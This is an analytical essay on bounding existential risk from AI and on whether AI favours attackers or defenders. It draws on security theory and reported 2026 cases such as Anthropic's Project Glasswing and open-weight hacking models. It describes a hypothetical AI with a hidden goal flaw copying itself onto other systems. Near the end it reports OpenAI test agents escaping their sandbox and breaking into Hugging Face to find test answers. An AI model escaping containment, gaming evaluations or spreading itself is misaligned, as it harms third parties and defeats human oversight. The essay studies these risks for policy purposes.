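*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds this accumulation into a model of an AI lab. The lab divides its computing power among serving customers, making models more capable, and doing safety research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces the danger from every later model. The danger has two sources. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, and it accrues every month. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. During a pause, step hazard stops but state hazard continues.

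The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of control over AI. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which takes 18 months at full speed. The regulator wants to keep the monthly risk below about 1% and to delay development by at most a year, so that a rival cannot take the lead. Without protection, the final AI would carry about 57 times the permitted risk, so the lab would have to halve the risk about 5.8 times. Each halving would take 2.9 months even if the lab devoted all its computing power to safety, so the work would take at least 17 months.

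Gan finds that if safety research is productive enough, the lab can keep both promises by doing that research first and then following its original development path. By then it has more computing power, so development needs a smaller share and the rest can go to further safety research. In one version, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. The numbers come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. Gan also assumes a regulator able to bind the lab, which a distributed plan may not have. Still, the result shows how much a bounded-risk plan could gain by building protection before the danger arrives.

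The ceiling is close to one the AI Futures Project proposed as an example, a cap of 1% existential risk per company per month. A company exactly at the cap would carry about 11% risk over a year, and five such companies with independent risks would together carry about 45%. A cap like this can only be temporary, because it limits the rate of risk while the total keeps growing.

The number of companies matters even more when access to AI is wide. If the number of groups able to cause a catastrophe doubles every decade, the risk from each group has to halve every decade to keep total risk steady. To halve the total each decade, the risk per group has to fall by three quarters. Supporters of open-weight models need defences that improve at roughly that pace, or that work equally well however many attackers there are.

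Technology can also advance too fast for safety measures to bound the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a world in which safety measures improve over time, so that if technology stood still, the yearly risk would fall with the inverse square of the time elapsed. But technology also advances, which raises the danger. If that danger grows more slowly than time itself, say with its square root, the total risk stays finite. If it grows somewhat faster than time, catastrophe is eventually certain. The yearly risk can fall in both cases, so a decade of declining risk would be encouraging but wouldn't by itself show that the total was bounded.

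*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a worse case, in which AI does nothing to mitigate existential risk and the risk rises as AI becomes more advanced and produces more. Faster growth then means a higher yearly risk. In one version, the yearly risk levels off at a maximum, which is better than rising indefinitely but still makes catastrophe certain eventually.

### Is this a time of perils?

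A plan that promises declining risk needs a reason to expect the decline. Many writers on existential risk believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", meaning that the risk is high now but will drop to a low level if people survive this period. Thorstad examines this belief in *High risk, low reward*, which challenges the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. He begins with a world where the risk is the same in every century. If that risk is 20%, the expected future is worth only four times as much as one century of human life. Preventing a catastrophe this century adds little value, because another will probably come soon.

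Thorstad shows that the time of perils would change this only if it is short and the risk afterwards is very low. An action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth about 16 centuries of human life if the perilous period lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.1% a century. If the period lasts twenty centuries, the same action is worth less than half a century.

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a drop. One is that humanity will grow wiser, for example by becoming more united. But some countries already hold more than 5% of the world's population, so a united world would have at most about twenty times as many people to protect as they do. That is much less than the improvement required. Another reason is that people will settle other planets. This would help against asteroids, but much less against a superintelligent machine or an engineered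 disease, either of which could probably reach Mars. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thorstad argues that if technology drives the risk and is advancing rapidly, somebody has to explain why the risk should fall.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that as people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them, while the future they could lose becomes more valuable. They should therefore become willing to give up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk would rise at first and then fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Risk would follow this path only if the value of extra consumption diminishes quickly enough and society can use its growing wealth to reduce the risk without becoming poorer.

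In an illustrative simulation by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the risk is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, which gives humanity roughly a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ahead ten years technologically would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would spend less time in danger. In a later version (2025), they conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises the risk is typically positive.

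For AI, this mechanism looks far too slow. With the numbers in the simulation, the yearly risk eventually halves only about every 170 years. A risk that started at 1% a year and fell at that rate would add up to about 92% over all time. The argument for speed is also weaker when the danger comes from introducing a technology, as with Gan's step hazard, than when it comes from living with one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that if each invention carries a one-time risk, like a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, inventing it sooner doesn't reduce the risk, but never inventing it might.

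Thorstad's criticisms concern an earlier version of the model. He objected that it treated consumption as the source of the risk when most of the danger comes from technology, and the later version makes the risk depend directly on technology. He also objected that safety research can create dangers, since technology that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum post making the same argument, thought the earlier result depended on safety research reducing risk exponentially and fast. Assuming this is close to assuming what a distributed plan has to show.

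His objection about cooperation still applies and is especially serious for distributed plans. The economic model has one planner who makes the best choice for everyone. In reality, safety is a global public good, so each country would like the others to pay for it, and the world will tend to get too little. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* added that fear of being conquered can make countries spend on dangerous technology however rich they become. A distributed plan is most likely to work with defences that benefit whoever pays for them. A bank that secures its own computers avoids theft even if no one else does the same. But a country that searches for unfamiliar pathogens mostly protects other countries, so such work needs another source of funding.

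### A thousand years before failure

Convergence Analysis rejects the idea that existential risk could be managed continually without ever becoming negligible, calling any non-negligible amount "unsustainable". Yet its own test for an endgame is an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years, which is easier to meet than negligible risk.

If the yearly risk is constant, an expected thousand years before catastrophe means a risk of about 0.1% a year. That is nearly 10% a century, and about 870 times the upper estimate for natural extinction. An expected 300 years means about 28% a century. Neither risk would ordinarily count as negligible, and if either continued forever, catastrophe would be certain. Nuclear deterrence, which Convergence Analysis judges to be a failure, would pass the thousand-year test if its existential risk were below 0.1% a year.

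The standard can be made consistent by allowing an endgame to be temporary. Elsewhere in the essay, Convergence Analysis says that the risk should be negligible either indefinitely or for long enough that humanity can carefully plan its future. If humanity needed fifty years to find something better, a yearly risk of 0.1% would add up to about 5% over that time. The standard would then limit risk over a stated period and require improvement later. A distributed plan could try to meet it too.

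Expected time to failure is an awkward measure here. A plan with an even chance of killing everyone in its first year and perfect safety afterwards has an infinite expected time to failure, because half of the possible futures never fail. The same is true of the 14% example. The average is therefore not useful for measuring danger concentrated at the beginning, which is when most people expect the danger from AI.

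### Does a securing actor end the risk?

A securing actor, such as a world body or a friendly superintelligence, might bring the risk from reckless projects close to zero once it can stop all of them. This seems to be an advantage, but the plan's total risk also includes the risks the actor itself creates.

An actor can fail, and if a moratorium collapses after forty years, the original danger returns, perhaps with much better computers available. A moratorium also gives up any help advanced AI could provide against other threats. Convergence Analysis notes that such help might reduce nuclear, biological and climate risks, so a plan that removed only AI risk could still leave humanity in danger.

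Someone can also take control of the securing actor. Convergence Analysis discusses a proposal by the writer Samuel Hammond for a "bounded leviathan" that stays under human control. Human control would let people correct mistakes, but it would create a point of failure that malicious or unwise people could exploit. A leviathan outside human control would avoid that weakness, but any mistake in its construction would be much harder to undo.

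A mistake that nobody can undo may itself be an existential catastrophe, because Ord's definition includes an unrecoverable dystopia as well as extinction. *AI acceleration* describes his "world in chains", in which a global totalitarian regime uses surveillance and indoctrination to make resistance impossible. An actor that prevented every AI disaster by creating this world would still have caused an existential catastrophe.

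Some invented numbers show how this affects the comparison. Suppose a leviathan has a 10% chance of being badly designed from the start, and after that a 0.05% chance each year of breaking down or falling into the wrong hands. Its total risk over the first century is about 14%, the same as for a distributed plan whose risk begins at 1% a year and halves every decade. In later centuries the leviathan does worse, unless it also becomes more reliable with time. If the distributed plan's defences stop improving after twenty years, its risk stays at 0.25% a year and it does worse than the leviathan.

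Supporters of a securing actor can fairly say that a single institution is easier to inspect and improve than a world of independent developers, and that it might become more reliable every year. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests that a benign superintelligent singleton could neutralise the other existential risks, though it accepts that the singleton would have to suppress them permanently. Thorstad leaves open whether AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under one entity, because the question was too large for his paper. The case for a securing actor may therefore be strong, but it is also a bounded-risk argument, because it depends on the actor's own rate of failure being low or falling.

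### One standard for every plan

Every plan should be held to the same requirement, which is to bound total risk rather than end it. Requiring a distributed exit to end all risk while assuming that a world government never fails would prejudge the comparison. It would be just as unfair to count the ways a government could become a tyranny while ignoring what a thousand independent developers might release.

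Each plan should specify a limit on risk and the period it covers, such as a 5% risk of existential catastrophe over the next century, and explain why the risk would stay low or keep falling after that. The limit has to cover the years before the plan takes effect, when people are still inventing and installing defences under a distributed plan, or racing or negotiating to put a securing actor in place. It also has to cover the risk of permanent tyranny, whether a securing actor imposes it or a company does after winning a contest among supposedly balanced powers.

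Nobody can measure these totals precisely, and a limit of 5% would be hard to tell from one of 10%. The requirement is still useful because it exposes missing steps. Someone who expects defence to improve has to say how fast and why attackers won't improve faster, and a proposal for a permanent guardian has to include who would replace it when it fails.

The right limit also depends on the alternatives. A total risk of 14% is far too high if another available plan would reduce it to 2%, but it is a great improvement if the risk would otherwise be 75%.

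## What decides whether better AI helps attackers or defenders?

A distributed plan can bound the total risk only if defence keeps ahead of attack, and better AI will help both sides. Scholars of international security studied a similar problem long before modern AI, because states also have to protect themselves without a higher authority to enforce the rules. They use the term "offence-defence balance" for how hard attacking is compared with defending.

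### When one side's safety alarms another

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) described the security dilemma, which many later writers take as their starting point. Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, so they arm in response even if nobody wants a war. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but states often cannot protect themselves so harmlessly. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy strong enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

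Jervis argued that two things determine how bad the dilemma gets. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, and the other is whether states can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence. Together they give four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Attack and defence look the same | Peaceful states have to behave like aggressors | States alarm one another, but all can be fairly secure |
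| Attack and defence look different | Peaceful states can show their intentions, but aggression may succeed | Peaceful states are safe, and aggressors give themselves away |

The advantage depends on the relative cost of attack and defence and on the benefit of striking first. If a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of attack, states can probably avoid an arms race. But in a crisis, a state that expects the first blow to settle the war will be tempted to strike. In 1914 European leaders believed that attack had a large advantage. Trenches and machine guns had in fact made defence much stronger, and Jervis thinks that leaders who understood this would have rushed to their own trenches instead of attacking.

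The theory is most encouraging for a distributed exit when defence has a big enough advantage and states are roughly equal in size. Aggression is then next to impossible, so Jervis concludes that the lack of a world government matters relatively little. But states are few and hard to destroy, and a state that loses a province can recover, so it can wait and see what a rival does. AI could give dangerous capabilities to thousands of groups, and if the first successful attack is irreversible, waiting to see what they do is too dangerous.

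Improving defence a little may not help. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they then pay for large arsenals and still fight large wars. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quicker and cheaper. A partial improvement in defence could therefore make an ordinary conflict worse. The model is little help in judging an engineered plague or an AI takeover, where a quick defeat could kill everyone.

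### Each conflict has its own balance

The Course Correct's *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance*, a blog essay critical of some defensive acceleration, argues that a technology has no single offence-defence balance, because the balance depends on the particular attacker, defender and objective. Suppose Countryland has to spend $3 on attacking Nationplace for every $1 that Nationplace spends on defence, a ratio of 3:1 that favours the defender. But Nationplace has built its whole army for attack, and Countryland is exposed, so when Nationplace attacks, the ratio is 1:6, which favours the attacker.

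Multiplying the two ratios gives 1:2, which favours attack overall. Countryland is bad at attacking but even worse at defending, so defence costs it twice as much as attack. Nationplace is good at both but better at attacking. So both have a reason to strike first, even though one of the two ratios looks reassuring. An AI lab and a rival government could be in the same position if each found it easier to sabotage the other's computers than to protect its own.

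### How the balance changes as both sides improve

The balance can also shift when both sides do more of what they already do. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) give the example of a country building a border wall. A wall along half the border achieves little because the attacker goes around it, so doubling its length makes it much more than twice as effective. They suggest that France had a similar problem in 1940. Its Maginot Line of fortifications did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the defenders might have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

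Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in the search for software flaws. An attacker wants a "zero day", a flaw that the software's developers and users do not know about. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability x. The attacker can use a flaw only by finding it, which has probability x, while the defender misses it, which has probability 1 − x. The expected number of flaws open to attack is therefore

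100 · x · (1 − x).

This assumes that every flaw the defender finds gets fixed. If users leave a tenth of the fixes uninstalled, the number becomes 100 · x · (1 − 0.9x).

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Open flaws if users install every fix | Open flaws if users never install a tenth of the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.1 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 27.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 17.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 |

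When both sides have poor tools, they find few flaws, and mostly different ones. As tools improve, the attacker at first finds more flaws that the defender has missed. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further improvement leaves the attacker fewer to use, because the defender has already found most of them. The same kind of progress in AI can therefore help attackers for some years and defenders afterwards. It is hard to know which stage a real program has reached, because nobody knows how many flaws it contains.

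The last column matters more for policy. When x is 1, the defender finds every flaw, but ten are still open, and better discovery cannot close them.

Delay has a similar effect, even if everyone eventually installs every fix. Suppose attackers and defenders discover the same ten new flaws each month. About 30 flaws are open at any time if fixes take three months to reach users, but only about one if they take three days. A defender with excellent AI whose customers update slowly could easily be worse off than one with mediocre AI and automatic updates, especially since a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was.

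The model also shows how much early access matters. If the attacker finds each flaw with probability a and the defender with probability d, the number left open is 100 · a · (1 − d). Suppose a new AI raises the chance of finding a flaw from 0.5 to 0.9. Five flaws are left open if only defenders have it, compared with 45 if only attackers do. A developer that gives defenders a new model first can therefore greatly reduce the number of open flaws, provided defenders use the time to install fixes as well as find flaws.

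Garfinkel and Dafoe relax several of the model's assumptions. If both sides use similar automated tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which favours the defender, because the attacker gains nothing from a flaw that the defender has already fixed. This is a modest argument for wide access to the same AI models, since an attacker with a secret model is more likely to find a flaw nobody else has seen. The defender's eventual advantage also depends on finding flaws faster than programmers add new ones. AI that writes a great deal of careless code could prevent the defender from ever gaining that advantage.

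### One weak point against many

An attacker may need only one open flaw, so counting open flaws often makes the defender's position look better than it is. When each side finds 90% of flaws (x = 0.9), the expected number of open flaws is only nine, but the attacker is almost certain to have at least one. That chance is still about 63% at x = 0.99, and it falls to about 10% only at x = 0.999. Defence does eventually win as x rises, but at a much higher x than the expected number of open flaws suggests.

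Defenders have to secure many vulnerabilities, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) call this the many-to-one problem in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the American security think tank CNAS, describes the same advantage in computer security and warns that frontier AI may increase it, partly because the most capable models are becoming more expensive to run. The cost hurts defenders more because they have to check an entire network, while an attacker can concentrate on one part of it.

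The usual answer is to put several barriers in the attacker's way. If an attack has to pass three independent barriers, each of which fails a tenth of the time, it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. Otto and SammyDMartin make the common comparison to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. In their invented example, a logistics AI called LogiCore-7 passes its safety tests with a hidden flaw in its goals and starts copying itself onto other systems. A separate security agency notices strange network traffic, another monitor detects unusual computer use, and people isolate the AI before it can do much.

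Layers of defence help only when the attacker has to go through all of them. Cyber, biological and physical attacks may instead be alternative routes to the same catastrophe, which lets the attacker choose the least defended one. If the defences on four routes each have an independent 95% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is 81%. The extreme case is Otto and SammyDMartin's "single domain theorem", that the whole defence fails if attackers can win in one domain and winning there is enough for a takeover. This is true almost by definition, but it is a serious problem for Buterin's hope that strong defences in some domains can compensate for weak ones in others. Strong defences can compensate only when an attack depends on more than one domain, for example when someone has to hack a laboratory to misuse its equipment.

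### Cyber, biological, physical and persuasive threats

Otto and SammyDMartin estimate the current balance between attackers and defenders in several domains, though they call these estimates speculative. Their reasons are more useful than the estimates because AI helps defenders differently in each domain.

In their view, **cyber threats** moderately favour attackers. Defenders can use AI to spot unusual activity, write fixes automatically and prove that programs lack certain flaws. Their great advantage is that a fix takes almost no effort to copy, so one good engineer can protect a million computers. The main doubts are whether formal proofs can cover very large programs and how quickly organisations will adopt the defences. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine existing arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. It also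 predicts that some of AI's earliest and largest effects will be in this domain, because the contest is entirely digital and developers can quickly use the results to train better AI.

**Biological threats** strongly favour attackers, by the same estimates. AI could help defenders detect an outbreak and design a vaccine within days or weeks, and laboratories can share the design as easily as a software fix. But defenders still have to make billions of doses and persuade people to take them. Otto and SammyDMartin mention vaccines that would spread from person to person, which would shorten the delay but leave people little choice about receiving them. Some protections, such as filtered indoor air, work without anyone identifying the disease. They avoid the wait for a vaccine, but builders have to install them room by room. Biology may not follow the curve for software flaws, and Garfinkel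 and Dafoe leave pathogens for future work.

For **physical threats**, the answer depends on the situation. AI can improve surveillance and coordinate defences against drones, but power stations and transport hubs need new equipment, which takes years to buy and install. More investment on both sides may not help the defender even in the long run. Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss a simple model in which defenders fire two interceptors at each missile, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of destroying it. About 1% of the missiles get through. An attack with ten missiles will probably fail, but one with a thousand will land about ten, even if the defender still fires two interceptors at each missile. Defensive drones might do better, because they can hover around a target and fight several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it plausible but far from certain that enough drones could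 close off the airspace completely.

**Persuasion** is the hardest to judge. AI can produce propaganda for millions of people or tailor an argument to one person's weaknesses. Defenders can label where material came from, and an AI adviser could warn someone about manipulation. Otto and SammyDMartin do not know whether truth has a natural advantage at scale, or whether AI could overcome an individual's strong convictions. Corrections are as easy to copy as lies, but defenders can't make anyone believe them, and people who distrust the defender may reject even a true warning.

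The law also limits what defenders can do. A security company can usually act only on its clients' systems, and the police can act only within their territory and after someone has broken a law. An army that disables a foreign AI may start a war. An attacking AI, by contrast, can steal money and computing power wherever it finds them. This weakens Christiano's free-energy argument, because law-abiding AI will not exploit opportunities to steal. Public trust, legal access to money and staff, and help from the authorities partly offset the defenders' disadvantage.

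Another difficulty is attribution, or working out who carried out an attack. Jervis observed that deterrence can have the same effect as strong defence. Nobody could block a nuclear attack, but attacking made no sense if the victim could destroy the attacker in return. Deterrence requires that the victim can identify the attacker and that the attacker fears retaliation. The source of a cyberattack may be unclear, an engineered outbreak may at first look natural, and retaliation might do little harm to a rogue AI with copies on many computers. Better AI could help both investigators and attackers trying to hide. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite work by the political scientist Jon Lindsay suggesting that, as cyberattacks grow, the difficulty of staying anonymous may rise faster than the difficulty of attribution.

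### Can anyone label a technology in advance?

Defensive acceleration (d/acc) depends on identifying defensive technologies before anyone knows how people will use them, which Convergence Analysis lists as one of its main difficulties. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likewise calls the overall balance between AI's harmful and protective uses unclear and often contentious.

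Diplomats had the same argument at the disarmament conferences between the world wars. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis gives plenty of evidence for this view. Both police and criminals wear bulletproof vests. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive because they are used only when enemy planes arrive. Software that finds security flaws is an even clearer case, since attackers and defenders can run the same program.

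The British foreign secretary, John Simon, replied to Madariaga's side that practical people could see that some weapons were clearly offensive or clearly defensive, even without a fine line between the two. Jervis largely agrees, and his discussion of tanks suggests a good test. A technology leans towards attack if an aggressor would need it even against an opponent who lacked it. Germany needed tanks to break through French lines whether or not France had any, but France would not have needed them if Germany had had none. By that test, air filters and proofs that software is safe are clearly defensive, but an AI that finds software flaws is not clearly defensive.

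The Course Correct argues that even a clearly defensive technology can make an attack more likely. In its example, Countryland builds walls so good that almost nothing crosses its borders. Another country, Stateground, has a stock of contagious biological weapons, which it has never used for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls remove that fear. The essay describes expecting safety mainly from inventing more defences as "naive defensive acceleration", and recommends putting more effort into alliances and into institutions that can investigate and stop threats.

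Supporters of d/acc can best reply that its standard is comparative. Buterin asks whether a technology helps defence more than attack, and whether it spreads power or concentrates it. Neither question requires labelling a technology as purely defensive or offensive, and the second partly addresses the objection about walls. If only one country had a vaccine, it could release the disease safely, but it would lose that advantage if everyone had the vaccine. Supporters would still have to watch for cases like Stateground, where a barrier protects the attacker by accident.

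The reply works well for filters, vaccines and verified software, but much less well for general-purpose AI. A model that helps a hospital find flaws in its software can also help a gang find them, and training it to be better at one usually makes it better at the other. Whether the model is called defensive matters less than who gets it first and whether the hospital has installed the fixes by the time the gang has a copy.

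## How has defence with widely shared AI fared so far?

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It withheld the model from the public and gave access to organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar (Anthropic, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, calls this reasoning "defenders-first".

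This scheme, Project Glasswing, is a real-world trial of the head start that looks so valuable in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws. It is only partly a trial of a distributed plan, because although many organisations did the repairs, one company decided who could use the model.

### What Mythos found

According to Anthropic's May 2026 update, *Project Glasswing*, about 50 partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

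Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and Mythos rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real but only 62% were serious. The headline totals for open-source software are therefore too high, but if the 62% rate held for all 6,202, nearly 3,900 would be serious.

It is harder to tell how much of this required Mythos. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. On that combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

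There was no equally good benchmark for finding flaws, so Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations had put on public record. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use of the model, so the jump may partly reflect a much bigger search. Mythos found just one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data that its maintainers had already checked with several AI scanners. Epoch AI also cites a start-up, AISLE, which says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. That is weaker evidence, because recognising an already located flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

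Defenders could probably have used models they already had to find many of the same flaws as Mythos, if someone had paid for the search. Restricting Mythos may have helped more by keeping attackers from using it to exploit flaws than by giving defenders a unique tool for finding them.

### Most of the flaws are still open

Fixing flaws has turned out to be much slower than finding them. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count for open-source software, which covers flaws of every severity that its models found in the year to 2 November 2026:

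| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without an outside check | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. Some of the reports were only days old, and maintainers usually get 90 days before the details become public, so the share should rise. But Anthropic counts a flaw as fixed when the maintainer releases the repair, even if hardly anyone has installed it.

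Garfinkel and Dafoe's model shows how much gaps in patching could matter. Suppose attackers and defenders each find 90% of a program's 100 flaws, but users have fixes for only 12% of those the defenders find. About 80 flaws are then open to attack. If each side found only half of the flaws but users installed every fix, 25 would be open.

The delay comes mostly from human work. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, write to the maintainer and design a repair. The maintainers of open-source software are often volunteers. A serious flaw that Mythos finds takes two weeks to fix on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they were already flooded with poor AI-generated ones. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its own reports without an outside check, in some cases because maintainers preferred that. Three of Anthropic's totals fell in November,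 and its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many of the reported flaws were duplicates.

Companies that repair their own code are much faster than open-source maintainers. Customers of Claude Security, a product built on a less capable public model, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. That is more than three times what open-source maintainers had fixed by November, although the two sets of flaws may differ in seriousness. This is encouraging for a distributed plan, because paid staff can already do a lot of good with widely available models. But much of the software that everyone shares depends on unpaid people to fix it.

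Outsiders at first had difficulty checking Anthropic's account. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, found that the public ledger listed only 27 fixed flaws nearly three weeks after its launch. The record has since grown, and Anthropic's findings now have 733 official identifiers, but Anthropic keeps the details of most flaws secret until the disclosure period ends.

Slow repair is also more dangerous than it used to be, because AI can now work out some attacks from published fixes, a task that once took rare expertise. In a test by Anthropic, Mythos Preview built 8 working attacks by itself from 18 recent Firefox fixes. Anthropic's public models could also build some when the company switched off their safeguards.

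Organisations were already slow to fix security flaws before such models existed. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) found that organisations had completely fixed only about 54% of the flaws it examined in devices at the edge of company networks, such as firewalls, and that the median repair took 32 days. Attackers were often quicker. Of the flaws that VulnCheck first saw attackers use in the first half of 2025, about 32% had been used on or before the day they were published.

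### Who received early access

The countries with the least influence over Glasswing also had the least access to it. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) considers middle powers, countries that matter in world politics but are not superpowers. Access initially went to twelve named partners, mainly American technology firms and banks, and more than 40 unnamed organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had access and the European Union had been offered it, but the rest of the world had neither access nor an offer. Chatham House uses earlier cyber crises to argue that middle powers are stronger when they work together.

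In early June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was extending the scheme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. That made roughly 200 in all, but Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools.

Those outside the scheme still benefit, mostly through software that they and the partners both use. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a hospital in Nairobi gets the fix with its next update. But no partner will install that update for the hospital or look for flaws in its own booking system.

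The American government also controlled access to Anthropic's models. On 12 June it ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released to the public (ASPI, *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). A defender abroad who relied on either model could lose it because of such an order, however well they had behaved. This is a strong argument for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once people have downloaded them.

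### How long the head start lasted

The same feature makes open-weight models useful to attackers. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. The first serious candidate appeared in August, when the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai considered the model so good at hacking that it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. The delay was about as long as it takes to fix one serious flaw.

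Sources disagree on whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treats it as the model that crossed the threshold. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places it where the best closed models stood six or seven months earlier. Counted back from August, that would be shortly before Glasswing launched in April, so GLM-5.3 may have fallen slightly short.

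Another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, largely settled the question when its weights came out in November. AISI tested it on simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that it did about as well as Mythos 5, which is modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. Neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 completed the hardest network. Defenders therefore had a head start of about seven months at most over anyone able to run a large open-weight model.

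The harm visible so far is much less than some people feared. In early October, Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. "Black October", reputedly the year's worst month for security news, then brought a wave of critical flaws in widely used software and reports of hacks. By the end of the month, Lambert still mostly held his view but was nervous about it. He mentions an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. He also points out that an attacker would still have to get people to the site, and that finding a flaw is only one step in causing harm.

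The number of critical flaws found is a poor measure of how well defence is working, because it rises when defenders search harder. Between The Hacks' *Black October and Cybersecurity's Urgency Problem* accepts that several of October's threats were real but objects to treating every flaw as an emergency, since organisations then cannot tell what to fix first. A better measure would be the damage from attacks that a prompt repair could have prevented. Even a good result on that measure would be weak evidence of how defence would fare against an irreversible catastrophe, since companies can recover from the kind of attacks seen in 2026.

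### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data, suffered an attack in July 2026 that no human had ordered. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face because they expected to find test answers there.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI linked it to activity on OpenAI's own systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a monitoring system flagged the intrusion, using a language model to separate real warnings from routine noise. The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and the company told the public on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, linked it to Hugging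 Face the next day and disclosed this on 21 July.

Hugging Face then had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, which it could run on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the stolen passwords in the log had to leave the company. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that open models allowed his team to do this "without asking anyone’s permission".

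This is the best real example so far of wide access helping a defender, and it fits Naam's picture of attackers facing people who also have good tools. The attack came from a closed lab, and an open model from another country helped clean up after it. Wide access helped with the response but did not prevent the break-in. The agents moved through several internal systems over a weekend and reached some private data. According to SANS, a security training organisation, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. The agents were looking for test answers, and a group trying to do as much damage as possible could have done more harm in the same time.

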